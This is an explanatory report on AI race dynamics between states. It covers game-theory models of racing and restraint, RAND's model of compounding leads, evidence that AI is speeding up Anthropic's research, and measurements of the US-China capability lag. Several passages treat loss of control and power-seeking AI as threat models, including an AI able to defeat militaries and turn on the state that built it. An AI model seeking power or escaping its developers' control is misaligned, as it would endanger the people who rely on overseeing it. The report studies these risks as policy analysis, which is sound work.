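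Disaster risk generally rises with m, because when m is low, luck decides the result and a state gains very little by giving up safety. The effect of information also depends on m. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. When capabilities are public, a state that sees it is far behind may stop competing, which lowers the risk. But closely matched states can also see that a small cut in safety might win, which is a strong temptation only if small leads reliably win.

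The danger also grows if the eventual loser can cause a disaster. Each state's precautions then slow only that state but partly benefit its rival, so both take fewer. This assumption probably fits AI better than assuming only the winner can do harm, because several developers test and release powerful systems before anyone has won.

The development of the atomic bomb illustrates how growing certainty can change behaviour. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. American spending rose steeply, and the first test went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

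False information about a rival can have a similar effect. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that he hoped to discourage the Americans, but the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

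Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model rather than test it, and building more missiles isn't the same as neglecting safety. Still, the missile race shows that a government can speed up because it wrongly believes its rival is ahead.

Related models also suggest that the laggard won't always be reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state decides whether to use a technology before learning how to reduce the technology's risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is the right size.

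### Does a bigger prize bring bigger dangers?

In RAND's model, the cost, c, stays the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. In the earlier example with B at 20, suppose the second country's acceleration adds another 20 to the cost. Each country then gets 30 if both accelerate, while a cautious country facing an accelerating rival still gets 34. Each would like to accelerate alone but would rather hold back if its rival accelerates. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A country could gain by convincing its rival that it will never slow down, which may be one attraction of tough public statements about winning.

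With B at 60, the same extra loss makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. The advice to speed up when a rival does therefore holds only if the second racer adds little danger. That might be the case if nearly all the risk came from the fastest project, but not if each project carried its own chance of an accident or the two pushed each other to take fewer precautions.

RAND's model also lets the prize grow without changing the danger. Katzke and Futerman reject that separation and argue that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. A believer in a decisive military advantage thinks that A is much larger than B. According to Katzke and Futerman, the same belief implies that c is very large too, for three reasons:

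- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat the world's strongest militaries would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own compatriots as well, which would make a coup much easier.

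They see three ways for a state to escape the danger of war, and a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but rivals could watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals might believe they could win, but only in a race too close to leave time for safety. Espionage is a further problem for the leader, because rivals who can steal its work can keep up, and rivals who can't have more reason to attack.

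Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. In RAND's example with B at 60, the required confidence was 80%. Both are coordination games, but a country in RAND's example would need much stronger verification before agreeing to slow down.

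The threshold is low because the gap between 10 and 2 is large, and those numbers are based on the assumption that racing alone is nearly as bad as racing together. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but someone who considered it very unlikely could accept much of their reasoning and still see a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument works against people who agree that the prize comes with the danger, but a government that believes in the prize and dismisses the danger would still race.

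They also give an example in which racing is rational for a state that takes the danger seriously. The United States is about to develop superintelligence, and its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it if they go ahead and a 20% chance that China will develop it instead if they stop. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

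The answer changes if the two outcomes are not equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States stopped, the chance of extinction would be 2% and the chance of Chinese domination would be 18%. Someone who cared only about human survival would stop, because the chance of extinction would be 10% if the United States continued. The answer would also change if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10%.

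### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) also describe three dangers of racing: losing the race, war, and loss of control. They begin with losing, which advocates tend to pass over.

They argue that war could result from the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities as well as from the fear of a pre-emptive attack. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but current assessments of AI capabilities are often wrong. Two countries could therefore each enter a conflict expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already compromised its systems in a cyberattack. A country that was falling behind might also automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

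On loss of control, they cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would leave less time to prevent this and draw money and staff away from that work. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. Schmidt and Wang had both helped persuade Washington that it was in a contest with China.

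Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share methods for making AI do what its developers intend, even if they can agree on nothing else. No state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

RAND's formula suggests that this policy could turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If shared research halved c from 10 to 5 while B stayed at 60, the payoff from accelerating against a cautious rival would rise from 78 to 83, which is more than the 80 from mutual caution. Both countries would then race and get 75, which is better than the 70 they would have got from racing before but worse than the 80 from staying cautious. Safety research still helps if a race is going to happen anyway, but it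 works best alongside some agreement on speed.

### Can restraint change what a rival does?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoffs favour racing, and then revise those payoffs. In the initial version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they think advocates underestimate its dangers. Technical work to align AI with its developers' intentions would address the risk of AI seizing power, but would not by itself prevent the deliberate misuse of obedient AI, a preventive war, a chain of social breakdowns, or a gradual transfer of power to machines as people rely on them more. Laws and institutions take time to adapt to such problems. Safety tests also lose much of their value in a race, because a developer under too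 much pressure to stop gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous.

They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. This equals the payoff for mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

Even with these revisions, racing is better against a rival that races (1 against 0) and no worse against one that holds back. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race, if its own choice didn't affect its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends heavily on their claim that it does. They argue that racing can persuade a rival that it must race too, while restraint leaves room for agreements that make racing less attractive.

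Their figures are only meant to rank the outcomes, but they can illustrate how large this effect would have to be. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of racing if the first country holds back, which makes restraint worth 2.1. If racing would raise that chance to 60%, racing is worth 1.8, and restraint is better. If it would raise the chance only to 40%, racing is worth 2.2, and racing is better. Restraint is better only if racing makes the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race.

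Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to a decisive advantage. This would reduce the expected gain from racing alone. They think deterrence would be temporary at best, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. They also consider it risky, because a threat to bomb a data centre could lead to nuclear war. They prefer safety agreements that countries can verify and enforce.

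### The best case for racing

Advocates of racing can accept much of this and still disagree about how likely the rival is to race. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figures, if a rival is more than two-thirds likely to race even when left alone, restraint cannot be the better choice, because racing against it could not make it one and a half times as likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, which they consider unrealistic. But an advocate needs only good evidence that the rival is already committed, so the dispute is largely about China's intentions.

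Another argument is that a large lead leaves time for caution. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up some of it to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, and takes every available precaution if the lead is large enough. A country might therefore do better to hurry now and slow down later than to go slowly throughout and reach the dangerous stage with a rival close behind.

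Speed may also help safety research directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that researchers may learn more from studying advanced models than weaker ones, and that advanced models could do some of the research. If so, slowing development would also slow safety research. They answer that a race leaves less time at each stage. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

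One weakness in the argument about a healthy lead is that Armstrong and colleagues assume chance determines capability before the race begins, so a team can't enlarge its lead by hurrying. In reality, trying to build a lead may cause the rival to speed up, leaving the gap as small as before. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Fear of a decisive advantage is a source of high enmity, so a comfortable lead may be least safe when both sides believe most strongly in the prize.

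Rendall and colleagues question whether the leading country would use its advantage as Aschenbrenner hoped. He seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either pressure China into accepting safety rules or disarm it at an acceptable cost. He also assumed that an American government would want those rules. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

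A leader can find it hard to slow down even after the reason for hurrying has gone. Newsweek reported in 1947 that Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

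## Could a lead in AI grow instead of fading?

Whether coming second in AI would be a setback or a disaster depends partly on whether the gap then grows or shrinks. Technological leads have usually shrunk as rivals copied the leader. People who expect AI to be different point to two kinds of feedback. One is recursive self-improvement, which would let the leader build each new model sooner. The other is economic feedback, in which better AI earns income that pays for more data centres, and wide use produces data and experience that help improve the next model. In both cases, the lead grows only if feedback adds to the gap faster than imitation reduces it.

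In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND to find out when a lead in AI would grow instead of fading. In a short online summary of the report, he notes that Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both faded, and asks what would have to be true for AGI to break that pattern.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

The model contains two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. It tracks four gaps between them:

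- Technology (Δx) is how much more productive the leader's AI and other methods are.
- Deployment (Δz) is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy.
- Hardware (Δh) is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy.
- Capital (Δκ) is how much more equipment of other kinds the leader has per person.

The gaps are logarithms, so a value of 0.1 means the leader is about 10% ahead, and 0.7 means it has about twice as much. Together, these gaps determine the gap in income.

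At the start, the leader enjoys a head start from outside causes. Once that ends, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens:

Yearly change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

Yearly change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

A negative λx means that the technology gap tends to close by itself, mainly because the follower learns from the leader. A negative λz does the same for deployment. β measures how much the leader's technology improves through wider use, and ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use. Sytsma calls the loop between them a development flywheel. If λx and λz are both negative, the lead grows when

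βρ > λxλz.

Suppose λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.20. Without feedback, the technology gap would halve in a little under five years and the deployment gap in three and a half. With feedback, the lead grows if the product of β and ρ exceeds the product of λx and λz, which is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows, but if β is only 0.1, the product is 0.02 and the lead fades.

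If the technology and deployment gaps both start at 0.10, imitation reduces the technology gap by 0.015 a year. Learning from use adds 0.02 a year if β is 0.2, so the gap widens, but only 0.01 if β is 0.1, so the gap narrows. The deployment gap holds steady at first, then follows the technology gap up or down.

The condition determines whether a gap will grow or shrink, but not how fast. In this example, the growing gaps end up doubling about every 26 years, while the shrinking ones halve about every 22. An observer would find it hard for a long time to tell which case they were in.

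### Turning income into hardware

If chips or electricity are scarce, the leader can't use AI as widely as it would like. A shortage might seem to protect the follower, but the leader can spend its higher income on more capacity. In this case, the lead grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ),

where μ measures how strongly an income gap feeds into the hardware gap, and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close.

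Sytsma matches a μ of 0.1 to spending about 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, comparable to a wartime mobilisation, and a μ of 0.003 to cloud spending in 2025. With λx at −0.15 and λh at −0.20, the lead grows once β exceeds 0.15 if μ is 0.1. If μ is 0.003, β would have to be almost 10, and Sytsma considers no values of β above 1. A lead can therefore grow through hardware only if spending is far heavier than in 2025 or the technology gap closes very slowly.

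Frontier AI companies have had more and more money to spend on compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the company with the most revenue to reinvest, OpenAI, did not extend its lead, since Todd's figures show it growing three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic, which started out smaller, grew about tenfold.

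Sytsma's hardware route suggests that people can overestimate how far a rival has caught up when it releases a good model. DeepSeek narrowed a gap in capability when it appeared to match American models in January 2025, but this did not give China more data centres or lead more Chinese companies to use AI. A lead in either of those areas could still grow.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random, simulating 20 years in each run. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and economies in which investment responds quickly or slowly to higher productivity. Sytsma singled out runs where the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

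Between 39% and 62% of runs reached the 100-fold gap and 20% to 24% converged, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In the rest, the gap was growing so slowly that the leader's income was on average only 30% higher after 20 years.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, they occurred in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. The share of runs that converged hardly changed. In this model, the head start affects how large the gap is when feedback starts to dominate, but it can't change whether feedback widens or narrows the gap, so a three-month lead could become decisive and a two-year lead could disappear.

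The headline figures depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, which could take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal probability. A positive λx means that advances in AI speed up further AI research, so a larger technology gap grows faster. In the simulations, a positive λx guarantees that the lead grows, so about 62% of the runs ended in a growing lead by assumption.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing research (a positive λx), 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and two through the development flywheel. A 100-fold gap appeared in roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing research and in 5% or 6% of the rest. Someone who gave self-reinforcing research a 10% chance but accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges would expect an extreme gap about 13% of the time instead of half the time.

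The evidence for the other ranges varies. Sytsma bases the rate at which deployment gaps close on the spread of smartphones, and the rate at which hardware gaps close on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He writes that β and ρ, the two numbers in the flywheel condition, are "entirely without empirical precedent". The positive values of λx have no historical precedent either. The strength of hardware bottlenecks, the productivity of AGI compared with people and the size of the leader's initial advantages are also guesses within deliberately wide limits.

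The model also keeps every rate constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap might grow very large but stay finite, rather than growing without limit. The model leaves out third countries and alliances, and assumes AGI does what its operators intend. It measures income, and Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone.

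### Acting early

Sytsma then took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and reran them, letting the follower respond once the leader's income first reached five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to build new capacity. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

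| Response | Strength | Runs with self-reinforcing research | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When AI research speeds up further research, little works once the gap is fivefold. Strong denial then succeeds 12% of the time, compared with about 25% if the follower begins early. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The case for this is weaker when research does not speed itself up. Under that condition, tripling the strength of denial at a fivefold gap raises its success rate from 30% to 93%, although these figures come from only about 80 runs.

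A government that took this advice would obstruct a rival before it knew whether the rival's lead would grow. Sytsma does not recommend a particular policy, but he warns that waiting for certainty has a downside. A rival that expected to be obstructed would have reason to hurry or hide its progress. The belief that leads compound could therefore make both sides act sooner and on less evidence.

Sytsma models a follower holding back a leader, so American chip controls fit neither of his responses. The United States is usually considered the leader, and its controls are an attempt to slow a follower that is trying to catch up.

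### Can software improve itself?

Sytsma cites Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examines whether AI could speed up its own progress through better software alone. By Sytsma's account, they find that recent software progress has had the same effect as doubling compute about every six months. If AI took over AI research, they think software could plausibly improve three to six times faster, which would cut the doubling time to one or two months.

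Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, and that research produces still better software. This loop speeds up if each round adds more research capacity than the next round needs, and slows down if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than research capacity.

The usual reply is that researchers must test their ideas, and tests need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

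(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

If compute stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times faster, and a hundred times as much makes it less than 13 times faster. To make progress ten times faster with ten times the labour, a company would also need ten times the compute.

Under this formula, the loop is weaker but still possible, because more labour always helps to some extent. A stricter bottleneck would stop the loop if extra ideas were worthless until chips became free to test them. A shortage of compute doesn't necessarily help the follower, though. If experiments limit progress, the developer with the most chips can run the most experiments, which may preserve its lead.

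### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code each quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The company added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* describes a more direct test, in which each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. But Anthropic did not think it had reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help.

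Anthropic has also set itself a warning line, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. It plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the line.

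METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assists human researchers and does not yet work alone. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

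The result surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Employees' impressions are a poor guide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold increase in research labour would make progress nearly four times as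 fast even with no extra compute, about double what METR found.

METR and Tadepalli also disagree about what is causing the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli replies that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments, which is separate. If he is right, a developer that automated its research without buying more chips would speed up less than Anthropic has.

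Before its stock market flotation, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee. A company selling shares has a reason to describe its technology as powerful, though this disclosure also warned investors of a risk.

Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks at OpenAI that agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives agents' success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and concludes that people remain central to the work. These figures measure how much agents can do, but a company can hand many tasks to agents without making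 discoveries any faster.

Tests outside the companies show a similar split between routine work and judgement. METR had earlier found that the length of tasks that frontier models could complete was doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real research than in benchmarks. OpenAI's figures support him, showing that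 its agents fail more than half the time on work that would take a person two to four hours.

AI is therefore probably speeding up at least one frontier developer, mostly by helping people with well-defined work. If people still have to choose what to study and judge the results, that could limit how much AI can speed up its own development.

### Why faster progress for everyone doesn't widen the gap

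How a doubling of Anthropic's pace affects its lead depends on its rivals' pace. Suppose two developers' software doubles in effectiveness every six months, and one developer is six months ahead, so its software is twice as effective. If both get access to AI researchers on the same day, and the doubling time falls to one month for both, the leader's software is still twice as effective. But its lead in time has shrunk from six months to one, because the follower now needs only a month to reach the leader's current level.

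The outcome is very different if each developer has to build its own AI researchers. The leader then speeds up six months before the follower does. Its software, which starts out twice as effective as the follower's, doubles six times in those six months while the follower's doubles once, so it ends up 64 times as effective. If automation cuts the doubling time to two months instead of one, it ends up eight times as effective. The gap stops growing once the follower has automated too, unless the leader's pace keeps rising.

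Sytsma's highest value for λx assumes that only the leader automates its research. He supposes that software progress becomes four times as fast, that half of it matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives as a lasting gap after imitation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.5. The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of software progress, in logarithms. If the follower's software progress also became three times as fast, the same calculation would give about 0.18, and if it matched the leader, the result would be zero. There is a further problem with using this number for λx. The calculation gives a fixed amount added to the gap each year, whereas λx multiplies the gap that already exists, so a leader that was already far ahead would pull away much faster in the model than the estimate implies.

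A self-improving leader's advantage therefore depends on how long it can keep rivals from getting the tools and methods that speed up its work. Rivals can use some of the same tools because developers sell access to their models, but Anthropic hasn't released its best models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions in METR's assessment, partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This precaution makes sense only if competitors could copy what Anthropic is doing.

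## How large are the leads, and how long do they last?

Rivals have usually caught up with the leading AI models within months. On 3 December 2026, the best model that anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best one on public sale. Most recent estimates of America's lead over China fall between three and nine months. That is well short of the two or three years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, although he thought a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion.

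### Turning test scores into months

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a cloud company. Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their best models, so how far open models lag behind closed ones roughly indicates how far China lags behind the United States.

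Researchers express a gap in months by looking up when the leader first reached the follower's score on a set of tests. The engineer Sebastian Raschka does this for each major open model, counting back from the day its weights came out to the release of a closed model that scored at least as well. He uses one fixed version of an index because test companies revise their indexes so often that scores from different years aren't comparable. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out. Nobody had released a better open model by 3 December, 29 days later, so the lag had grown by a day each day, to 93 days.

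Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* repeated a similar calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which smooths out these swings, and found an average lag of four months. Epoch AI had also compared Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025 and found that the Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Someone worried about a decisive advantage wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, and nobody can measure that until the follower gets there.

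The size of the measured lead also depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. The software developer Simon Willison reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American releases account for part of the change. But Artificial Analysis had also revised its tests, giving more weight to areas where Chinese models do badly, such as avoiding invented facts. Kimi's eight-point drop must come from the revision, since the model was the same.

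Open models also look better on tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index uses people's preferences instead. On the website Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a gap of 2.7%. The percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In February 2025, the Chinese model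 DeepSeek-R1 had trailed by only five points, which implies a nearly even split. Voters who mostly ask everyday questions may not notice that one model is much better at work few of them need.

The gap between the top two American developers is hard to measure in months because the order keeps changing. In Willison's October comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and the most capable models from OpenAI and Google had identical scores. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe that the labs swap places on the leaderboards every month.

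Other estimates of the lag are close to Epoch AI's. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated it at 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the American and British governments jointly tested the ability of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 to carry out cyberattacks and put the model about six months behind. It also reports that DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months.

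| Source of estimate | Follower and leader | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| US and UK governments | Kimi K3 and American models, cyber tests | Mid-2026 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
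| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

Graylin uses a lower estimate of two to three months to argue that export controls have failed. The gap was once estimated at 12 to 14 months, and it shrank as the controls grew stricter. The trend is less clear in other measurements. Epoch AI's average lag for open models was three months in an earlier analysis and four in 2026, and the lag on the 17 benchmarks has grown since its low in January 2025.

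### Models that outsiders can't use

Epoch AI and Raschka can date only the models that developers release. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in October and releases it at once. The public record shows a lag of six months, but the real lag is nine. If both companies waited three months before release, the public record would also show nine months.

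ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months before releasing them, while there is evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. Its author therefore adds two months to the American lead, but calls the figure a personal estimate.

This correction could also grow. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They warn that if a company automates its research, the gap between its internal models and those it sells could grow. Its rivals and the public would then be further behind than the leaderboards indicate.

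### What sixteen times the compute should buy

American developers lead Chinese ones by only six or seven months, despite having far more compute. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models.

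Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, it buys about 3.25 months:

Lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

The 6.5 months that Chinese companies recover are therefore worth two doublings. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise compares distillation to giving them four times as many chips. They perform as if the American advantage were fourfold rather than sixteenfold.

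These figures are rough. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues had estimated that the United States had a compute advantage of about 10 times and a lead of about eight months, and that the lead would have been about seven months longer without distillation. That implies a lead of about 15 months without distillation, while the newer estimate is 13 months despite a larger compute advantage. The newer estimate of distillation's effect rests on scarce evidence, mainly experiments that DeepSeek carried out with its R1 model.

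Those experiments do show that distillation can be powerful. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, up from about a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A company that trains on the resulting answers gets much of the benefit without having to run the failed attempts. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

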